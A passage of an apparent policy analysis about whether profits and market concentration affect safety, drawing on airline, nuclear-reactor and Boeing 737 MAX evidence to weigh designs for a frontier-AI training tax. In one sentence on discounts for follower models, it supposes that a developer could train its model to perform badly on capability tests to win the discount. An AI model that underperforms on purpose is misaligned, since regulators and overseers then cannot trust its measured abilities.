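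In the main model, an airline that makes D flights a year can expect

D × exp(b − 0.97m)

accidents, where m is the previous year's margin (0.05 for 5 percent). The term b covers everything else in the model, including the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of flights abroad, the conditions in Alaska and the year.

A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The evidence is only moderately strong, because if margins made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7 percent of the time.

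Good managers might run airlines that are both profitable and safe, which would link the two even if profits did not improve safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own average over the years. The estimated link became stronger and more precise, so differences in management are unlikely to explain it.

The link also depended on size. The table applies Rose's estimates to an airline whose margin falls by five percentage points.

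| Airline's flights per year | Change in accidents, 1957–86 | Change in reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 percent more | 23 percent more |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 9 percent more | 15 percent more |
| Over 225,000 | 3 percent more, indistinguishable from zero | 4 percent fewer |

Incidents are hazards that don't end in death, serious injury or major damage. They are common enough to show a clear difference between large and small airlines, which the accident data alone couldn't establish. But airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them. Rose points out that if struggling airlines hid incidents, the true link between low profits and incidents among small and medium airlines would be stronger than estimated.

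Rose suggests several reasons why large airlines differed. They may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. Rose couldn't distinguish between these explanations with the data. Even the small airlines in the sample were fairly large companies, since Rose left out commuter airlines.

Rose reports that William Evans found an almost identical effect among 105 airlines between 1970 and 1987, though the estimate was less precise. But Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) later examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when they were doing much better or much worse financially than in the recent past, according to BYU. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident.

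If Madsen is right, the danger is greatest when a company is so close to its target that a small saving could decide whether it gets there. Rose couldn't have found this pattern with a model in which risk can move in only one direction as the margin rises. Both studies find that finances affect safety, but they differ on whether the greatest risk comes from companies in serious financial trouble.

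### Why didn't deregulation make flying more dangerous?

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled US air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Because airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed on service. Rose describes the fear that they had also been providing extra safety and would stop once they had to cut fares. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that price competition had had a "deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

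Rose's yearly estimates show no increase in accident risk after airline deregulation in 1978. In a version of the model with a steady trend, accidents per flight fall by about 7 percent a year from 1957 to 1986, halving roughly every ten years.

This is consistent with a link between low profits and accidents. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would have been about 5 percent more common than otherwise, by Rose's main estimate. Eight months of the usual improvement in safety would have cancelled out that increase. The increase would also have been almost impossible to see, because it amounts to one extra accident in about six million flights.

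Better aircraft and air traffic control produced much of the long-term improvement in safety, and deregulation left them in place. It ended control of fares and routes but kept the FAA's safety rules. Insurers still charged risky airlines more, and crews could ask for higher wages to fly with them. Passengers probably put less pressure on airlines than insurers and crews did. The economist Ian Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and argues that market failures leave little difference in safety between mainstream airlines.

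Rose suggested using the results to decide which airlines the FAA should inspect more often. Rose didn't treat them as an argument for or against deregulation. Such an argument would require knowing how much deregulation changed profits, and whether airlines had been providing too much or too little safety before it.

### Did reactors become less safe when their owners had to compete?

For decades, regulated utilities ran US nuclear plants, and most utilities owned only one or two reactors (Davis and Wolfram). Regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices.

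*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that weren't. It uses difference in differences, which subtracts the change at unsold reactors from the change at sold ones. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1.2 to 0.7 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at unsold ones, the estimated effect of a sale would be 0.3 fewer shutdowns a year. The other 0.2 of the decline at sold reactors would be part of a national trend.

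Hausman looked at four measures of safety: unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also ran for more hours, which by itself should have produced more malfunctions.

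Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent improvement in the reactors' operating performance, measured by how much electricity they produced. The improvement came mainly from shorter outages, and the extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year.

The gain in safety is less certain than the gain in output. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it describes as data and method problems in this research. The estimated effect of a sale on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. That weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but it is not evidence that competition made them more dangerous. The correction covers only shutdowns, not fires or radiation exposure.

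The better performance may not have required private ownership, either. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study of Indian states that moved their power plants into separate companies but kept them in public ownership. Forced outages at the coal plants fell by 25 percent, though this result concerns reliability, not nuclear safety.

### How can lost revenue make a company safer?

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so almost all the income its owner loses during a shutdown would have been profit. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, estimates that a typical plant makes about $120,000 in profit from each extra hour of operation. At that rate, a 60-day shutdown costs the owner about $173 million.

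Suppose a maintenance programme costs $9 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 10 percent to 4 percent. The programme saves the owner an expected $10.4 million a year, so an independent owner will pay for it. A utility that could charge its customers for both the programme and the shutdown would make the same profit with or without the programme. Picker notes that the sales moved the cost of poor performance from customers to shareholders.

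The calculation works only if an unsafe plant has to shut down. Without a regulator to keep the plant shut, the same fault might stop it for six days instead of 60. The programme would then save about $1 million, and the owner would skip it. Hausman says the result depends on a strong regulator, and warns that the result may not hold for plants about to close, whose owners have little future income to protect.

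Profit can also work against safety. Suppose an engineer suspects a fault that has a 2 percent chance of causing a 60-day shutdown, and checking for it requires stopping the plant for two days. The check would cost $5.8 million in lost profit, while ignoring the fault would cost an expected $3.5 million. An owner who considered only its own finances would keep the plant running. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the industry have created new conflicts like this between public safety and companies' finances, and that safety regulation may have to change too. The industry's inspection body, INPO, offers some protection.

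None of Hausman's measures directly captures the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer malfunctions have a lower risk of disaster, which is plausible but impossible to check with so few disasters. The law also limits what an owner would have to pay after a disaster, so even a profitable owner has too little reason to prevent one.

### Boeing and its one large rival

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, the main competitor to Boeing's 737. The following July, American Airlines agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing announced the 737 MAX, choosing to update a 1960s design because a new aircraft would have taken years longer.

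Two of these planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The official US account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. New software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings. The Indonesian crew countered the software more than 20 times before losing control.

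The House committee's five main factors included production pressure and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Much of the commercial pressure came from Airbus. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. Boeing therefore had a reason to play down a new system that might require more of it.

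The FAA had delegated part of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on the agency's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the agency also sometimes overruled its technical experts. The House Transportation Committee blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Boeing and the FAA said the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed fixing if a plane that complied with them could crash twice.

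The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Boeing lost orders and replaced its chief executive, but stayed in the business. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which had already sold its production for years ahead.

A firm with only one rival can therefore have a strong reason to hurry but little risk of losing customers. Boeing made a profit of more than $10 billion in 2018, the year of the first crash, so lack of money doesn't explain what happened.

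One case can't show that a third manufacturer would have prevented the crashes, and an older case suggests that it might not have. In 1974 a DC-10 crashed near Paris after its cargo door blew open, also killing 346 people. McDonnell Douglas had built the DC-10 in a close race with Lockheed, while Boeing was selling large jets too. A cargo door had failed on another DC-10 two years earlier, and the FAA had accepted an informal promise of repairs instead of ordering them. Haste and lenient oversight were possible even with three American manufacturers.

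### Which studies are about profits, and which about concentration?

None of this research isolates the effect of having fewer competitors.

| Evidence | What changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rose's airlines | Each airline's margin from year to year | Whether more rivals make flying riskier |
| Airline deregulation | Fares, routes and the freedom to enter, all at once | The effect of each change |
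| Reactor sales | Owners, pricing and the number of reactors per owner | Whether larger owners are safer |
| The 737 MAX | A single case with no comparison | Whether more manufacturers would have helped |

Rose's model adjusts for each year, which removes the effect of anything that affected all airlines at once, including a general rise in competition. It therefore compares airlines having good years with airlines having bad ones. This makes the study good evidence about how profits relate to safety, but almost no evidence about how the number of firms does.

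In nuclear power, competition and concentration increased together. The new owners had to compete with coal and gas plants to sell electricity, while the three largest came to control a third of nuclear capacity. If each held a ninth, they would add only about 370 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for nuclear capacity, and the index for all electricity would be much lower. Frontier AI, with about four leading companies, is far more concentrated.

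The difference matters because taxes can change profits and the number of firms separately. In the earlier Cournot example, a use tax and a levy that only the newcomer paid both kept out the fourth firm, but only the levy raised the incumbents' profits. Rose's results therefore give no reason to expect the use tax to make the incumbents safer. The levy might make them safer if AI developers behave like the smaller airlines in Rose's study, but it might have no effect if they behave like the large ones.

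An AI developer can also lose money in a concentrated market, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did for years. Based on Rose's evidence, a regulator should look most closely at developers that are short of money, however many competitors they have.

### What carries over to AI?

The FAA can learn about safety from events that kill nobody. The airlines in Rose's study had 87 reported incidents per million flights in the 1980s, or 25 to 30 incidents for every accident. AI agents also misbehave often enough that the cases can be counted, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

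Counting near misses helps only if the details reach the people who need them. The day before the Indonesian crash, the plane had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention using the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

Reactors also changed little when they were sold, so Hausman could compare the same reactor before and after. An AI developer replaces its main model within months, so if its safety record changed after a tax began, researchers would struggle to tell whether the tax or the new model was responsible.

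The incentive that Hausman describes depends on a regulator that can stop an unsafe plant. The White House accord gives nobody that power over an AI model. The incentive also depends on accidents hurting the company's own business. A crash destroys the airline's plane and kills its customers, and a damaged reactor earns nothing. But a model that helps a criminal attack someone else still works, and its developer keeps selling it.

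Like a reactor, a trained model is expensive to create and relatively cheap to run, so a government could give AI developers a similar incentive by suspending unsafe models. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month after running costs, and a serious breach leads to a one-month suspension. Safety testing that costs $9 million and lowers the chance of a suspension by one percentage point saves the developer $10 million on average, so it is worth doing.

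Some taxes would weaken that incentive. A use tax that took 20 percent of the model's earnings would reduce the saving to $8 million, and the developer would skip testing. A 20 percent profit tax would also reduce the saving to $8 million, but if the developer could deduct the cost of testing, that cost would fall to $7.2 million and testing would still be worthwhile. A training levy wouldn't affect the calculation, because the developer would already have paid it, but it could leave a newcomer without the $9 million needed for testing.

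## Can a tax be designed to leave room for new entrants?

A tax on training AI models could keep some newcomers out and leave others with too little money for safety testing. Lawmakers could limit these effects by charging small developers less, returning the revenue to the industry, or supporting newcomers and safety work directly. But any of these measures can weaken the tax's effect on risk, and large companies may find ways to claim help meant for small ones.

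### Exemptions and graduated rates

Suppose a law puts a 10 percent tax on training spending once a developer spends $1 billion a year. If the tax applies to the whole sum, crossing the threshold costs the developer $100 million at once. Economists call this jump a cliff. Taxing only the spending above $1 billion avoids it.

| Training spending | Tax on the whole sum | Tax on the excess only |
|---|---|---|
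| $990 million | 0 | 0 |
| $1.01 billion | $101 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $900 million |

Both versions charge 10 cents on every dollar spent above the threshold, so they give a company that spends $10 billion the same incentive to train less. For any developer above the threshold, taxing only the excess is the same as taxing all spending and then giving back $100 million. That rebate is 5 percent of a $2 billion budget and 1 percent of a $10 billion budget.

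A cliff leads companies to bunch just below the threshold. A developer that spent $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion would pay $200 million for the extra training and $120 million in tax, so the extra training would have to earn $320 million. With a tax on the excess, it would have to earn $220 million. A cliff therefore discourages a small developer from growing, while an incumbent far above the threshold has no reason to shrink.

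A graduated tax could charge 10 percent on spending between $1 billion and $5 billion and 20 percent on anything above that. A developer that spends $2 billion would owe 5 percent of its budget, and one that spends $10 billion would owe 14 percent. But higher rates for larger developers give them a reason to split up. If the larger developer divided its spending equally between two subsidiaries, its total tax would fall from $1.4 billion to $800 million.

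A tax could prevent this by copying rules from SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company must count its affiliates' revenue with its own, and must add the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used in a model's original training run. But an affiliate is a company under common control, so a cloud company with a minority stake in a developer wouldn't count as one. It could pay for a nominally independent developer's training and let that developer claim the exemption.

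Sammet and Wale, in a proposal written for an AI governance hackathon, would tax training using a formula based on a model's size and the amount of training data. They prefer a linear formula because a developer then gains nothing by splitting the data into several small batches. They also want to exempt small models, which would restore some of the incentive to split. One reader objects that a developer could train parts of a large model separately and combine them afterwards.

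### Should the threshold depend on computing or revenue?

The legislators who wrote SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had to decide which developers could bear extra duties, though neither law is a tax. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At DeepSeek V3's reported cost per operation, a training run of that size would cost about $150 million. All developers of these models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

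Lawmakers set the revenue threshold partly for political reasons. They raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to JD Supra. The act exempted universities doing academic research, and it covered some small models trained to imitate larger ones if their computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with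 California*.

Under the New York law, companies that only use or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This exempts most AI start-ups from the law's requirements for frontier developers. Large developers also pay for the law's enforcement through shared assessments (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*), so a developer with little revenue avoids this fee.

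A company like Safe Superintelligence, which raised money without selling a product, would have been a large developer under New York's original test if it spent $1 billion training a frontier model. Under the revenue test, it wouldn't be one until it had customers. Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford, but a weak indicator of whether it is training something dangerous.

A tax could use both measures, basing the amount a developer owes on its computing and the payment date on its revenue. If a newcomer owed a $300 million levy but could wait two years at 5 percent interest, it would pay about $331 million out of sales, instead of the $469 million that raising the money from investors cost in the earlier example. But a company that went bankrupt before the payment was due would never pay, so a newcomer might give the levy less weight when deciding how much to train.

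A threshold set in computing operations also covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. This problem has already come up in the dispute over Anthropic's proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 requires a review every year, beginning by January 2027, to check whether its definitions still describe the frontier, but the reviewers can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

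### Does a small developer deserve a discount?

The main objection to a discount for small developers is that the danger comes from the model. If two companies train equally capable models with equal care, a corrective tax should charge them the same, even if one has 50 employees and the other 50,000. It may even be right to charge a small company more if it can't afford good security. SB 53's findings support sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but also state that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

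A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow. The reader suggests taxing a model only if its parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training) is at least, for example, 30 percent of the leading model's, and basing the tax on how far the count exceeds that threshold.

This argument is strongest when the danger is a race between developers. A record-breaking model shows rivals what is possible and may help its owner build the next one, so it speeds up the field much more than a model that only matches the record.

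The argument is weaker for misuse, because a criminal needs only one model that will help. If the leader guards its model well and a follower doesn't, the follower may add most of the risk. FAR.AI found large differences between developers' safeguards. A follower that releases its model's weights also lets users remove the safeguards. The delay still has some value, because software companies can use the months before an open model catches up to fix flaws found with the leader's model.

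For loss of control, the race models discussed earlier imply different tax discounts for followers. The discount should be large if only the winner can cause a disaster, but much smaller if any developer can. Nobody has measured how much more risk the first developer adds than its followers do, so the size of any discount would be a guess.

A discount for followers should at least depend on how far their models trail the frontier. Size isn't a reliable measure of that gap. DeepSeek's V3, for example, beat GPT-4 with far less computing. Tests of ability would be more accurate, but a developer could train its model to do badly on them to get the discount.

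### What happens if the government returns the revenue?

Economists use the term "revenue recycling" for returning tax revenue to the taxed industry. In the earlier Cournot market, with a − c = 100 and a fixed cost of 400, a tax of 20 per unit reduced the number of firms from four to three. Suppose the government returns all the revenue in equal shares, and each firm treats its share as a fixed sum.

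With N firms, each produces 80/(N + 1), as it would without the refund. It earns q² after tax and gets back 20q. Firms enter as long as

q² + 20q ≥ 400.

With five firms, each produces 13.3 and receives 178 + 267 = 444, which covers the fixed cost. With six, each would receive only 359, which is too little to cover it. The refund therefore supports five firms, one more than the market had without a tax.

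| | Firms | Total output | Total spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Tax of 20, no refund | 3 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Tax of 20, all revenue returned | 5 | 67 | 2,000 |
| Tax of 20, half the revenue returned | 4 | 64 | 1,600 |

The full refund still reduces the use of AI, but it leads to more training runs than there would be with no tax. That would suit someone worried about misuse by customers, but not someone worried about training. A partial refund avoids the extra training runs. Returning 45 to 83 percent of the revenue supports exactly four firms, though a government would need to know the industry's costs to find that range.

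Equal shares also give a company a reason to split. If one of the five firms registered a subsidiary as a sixth developer, it would collect two shares of the refund. The government could require each recipient to have trained a frontier model, but it would then be paying companies to train frontier models.

### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large boilers and other combustion plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, and returned almost all the money in proportion to the useful energy each plant produces (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010, *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*). A plant gets back about what it paid if its emissions per unit of energy are average, more if they are lower, and less if they are higher.

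The government refunded the money because the charge covered only large plants, and a plain tax would have put those plants at a disadvantage. Small plants were left out because continuous monitoring was too expensive for them. The refund also reduced opposition to a high rate of 40 kronor per kilogram. Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in three years. By 2024 they were about 57 percent below their 1992 level, although progress had stalled since the 2010s, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). In 2024, 288 facilities paid 573 million kronor at the current rate of 50 kronor per kilogram. Of their 415 boilers and other units, 113 got back more than they paid.

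The refund slightly weakens the incentive to cut emissions. Suppose a company produces a share s of all the energy:

1. It saves the charge, t, by emitting one kilogram less.
2. The pool of money to be returned also shrinks by t, so the company's refund falls by st.
3. Its net gain is t(1 − s).

No owner in Sweden has ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy in a year, so each has kept at least 88 percent of the incentive. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, conclude that a refunded charge works essentially as well as a tax if there are many producers. Frontier AI has only a few producers. A developer with 40 percent of sales would keep only 60 percent of the incentive, and the largest developer would keep the least.

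Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift* proposed returning only 60 percent of the money, partly to strengthen the incentive. Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige (2023), trade associations for forest and energy companies, opposed changing the charge, arguing that the refund rewards energy efficiency and had helped make such a high charge possible. A 60 percent refund would preserve 76 percent of the incentive for the AI developer with 40 percent of sales.

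The Swedish system moves money from small plants to large ones, because the best pollution controls are expensive and only worth buying at a large scale. In 2007, plants producing 25 to 50 gigawatt-hours a year emitted 330 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, while larger plants emitted 194. At that year's charge and refund, the smaller plants paid a net amount of about 5,200 kronor per gigawatt-hour, and the larger ones gained about 260.

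A refund based on sales could be even harder on newcomers. Suppose four developers each pay a $300 million training levy, and the government returns the $1.2 billion in proportion to sales. Three established companies with equal sales each receive $400 million, for a net gain of $100 million apiece. The fourth hasn't sold anything yet, so it loses the full $300 million and faces richer rivals. Equal shares, or refunds that a newcomer could claim once its sales began, would avoid this.

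### Should the tax be lower in a concentrated industry?

*Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) studies how carbon prices would affect the American cement industry. Its model extends the one in Ryan's earlier study of the industry's concentrated regional markets. Coastal plants also compete with imports that the carbon price wouldn't cover.

A tax equal to the full damage from carbon emissions would drive some firms out of the cement industry and make it more concentrated, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* If each tonne of carbon dioxide did $30 of damage, this tax would leave society $18 billion worse off. Cement would become scarcer, and equally polluting imports would replace much of the lost production.

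The researchers also tested ways of returning the money. Free permits based on past production kept more firms in business but gave them no reason to make more cement. Permits based on current production did much better because they worked like a subsidy on output. They left society better off once the damage exceeded $40 a tonne. In the working version, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) warn that existing refunds of this kind may be too generous.

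A lower tax was another solution. When emissions caused $45 of damage a tonne, the best carbon tax was $15 in inland markets and $5 on the coast. If the tax also covered imports, the best coastal rate rose to $25.

These results support Buchanan's 1969 point that, because firms with market power already produce too little, a tax equal to the full damage can cut their output too far. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from less pollution would usually be much larger than the loss from lower output. Their reply is more convincing for an AI tax that targets catastrophic risk than for one that targets everyday harms. A government could also tax foreign AI services sold to its residents, as the cement study suggests for imports, but it couldn't easily tax free downloads of foreign models.

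### Support for newcomers and safety work

Governments could give newcomers access to public computing. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for AI research and safety testing. Free computing would help developers that can't raise enough money, but would also make risky training cheaper unless the operators limited what users could do. Established companies could try to get access through university partners or start-ups they fund, and officials could favour well-connected applicants.

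Fee waivers are more limited. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, but it waives the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates. The company still has to carry out the clinical trials. An AI regulator could likewise waive a newcomer's audit fee but still require the audit. Large companies might try to qualify through small partners, so the regulator would need to check who funds a developer as well as who controls it.

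In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research. They argue that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and that a credit could make safety work profitable without putting American companies at a disadvantage. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety programmes.

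An ordinary tax credit for safety research would help incumbents most. A 20 percent credit on $100 million of spending is worth $20 million to a profitable company but nothing yet to one that owes no tax. To help newcomers too, the government could pay the credit in cash or let developers subtract it from a training levy, which a newcomer would owe even while losing money.

Companies with large research budgets could gain most from relabelling ordinary work as safety research. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, calls this "safety-washing" and suggests detailed documentation and industry benchmarks to counter it. These would help, but safety work is as hard to define for a tax credit as for an exemption. Taking back credits after an accident would also work poorly against a start-up with no money left.

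Tradable allowances would limit computing and let companies buy and sell the right to use it. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. In their model, computing has a running cost of a per operation, and a company can sell an unused allowance for b. Each operation it performs therefore costs a + b, and it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

operations, where k describes how performance improves with computing. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computing itself, the company uses 29 percent less computing.

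They expect efficient small companies to earn money by selling spare allowances. But their plan covers only the computing used to serve customers, because they fear that a cap on training would harm research. The plan is designed to save energy and make AI more accessible, so it wouldn't limit the size of a frontier training run.

If lawmakers extended the plan to training, entry would depend on who received the allowances. The simplest method gives each company free allowances equal to a fraction of its past use, so a newcomer would get none. Bornstein and Bedi prefer to multiply each company's current use of computing by an efficiency benchmark, but a company that hasn't started yet would still get nothing. Incumbents could also run extra computing to increase their future allowances, or hoard allowances to keep them from rivals. Auctions with limits on hoarding, or a reserve of allowances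 for new companies, would be better for newcomers.

The table compares the designs on whether they keep the incentive to reduce risk, keep entry open and resist avoidance.

| Design | Keeps the incentive? | Keeps entry open? | Resists avoidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold with a cliff | Yes, for large developers | Helps small developers but discourages growth | Poorly, because of bunching and splitting |
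| Tax only on computing above a threshold | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Fairly well, if affiliates and later training count |
| Exemption based on revenue | No, for laboratories that train but don't sell | Yes | Fairly well, but not against minority investors |
| Equal refund per developer | Partly, with few developers | Yes, and may attract too many | Poorly, because companies can split |
| Refund based on sales | Least for the largest developer | Poorly, for newcomers without sales | Fairly well, if sales are easy to measure |
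| Public computing | No, unless access has safety conditions | Yes | Depends on who chooses the users |
| Waiver of audit fees | Yes, if the audit remains | Helps a little | Fairly well, if funding and control both count |
| Credit for safety research | Rewards safety but doesn't discourage risky training | Only if newcomers can use it before they make a profit | Poorly, because of relabelling |
| Tradable computing allowances | Yes, if they cover training | Only with auctions or a reserve for newcomers | Depends on limits on hoarding |
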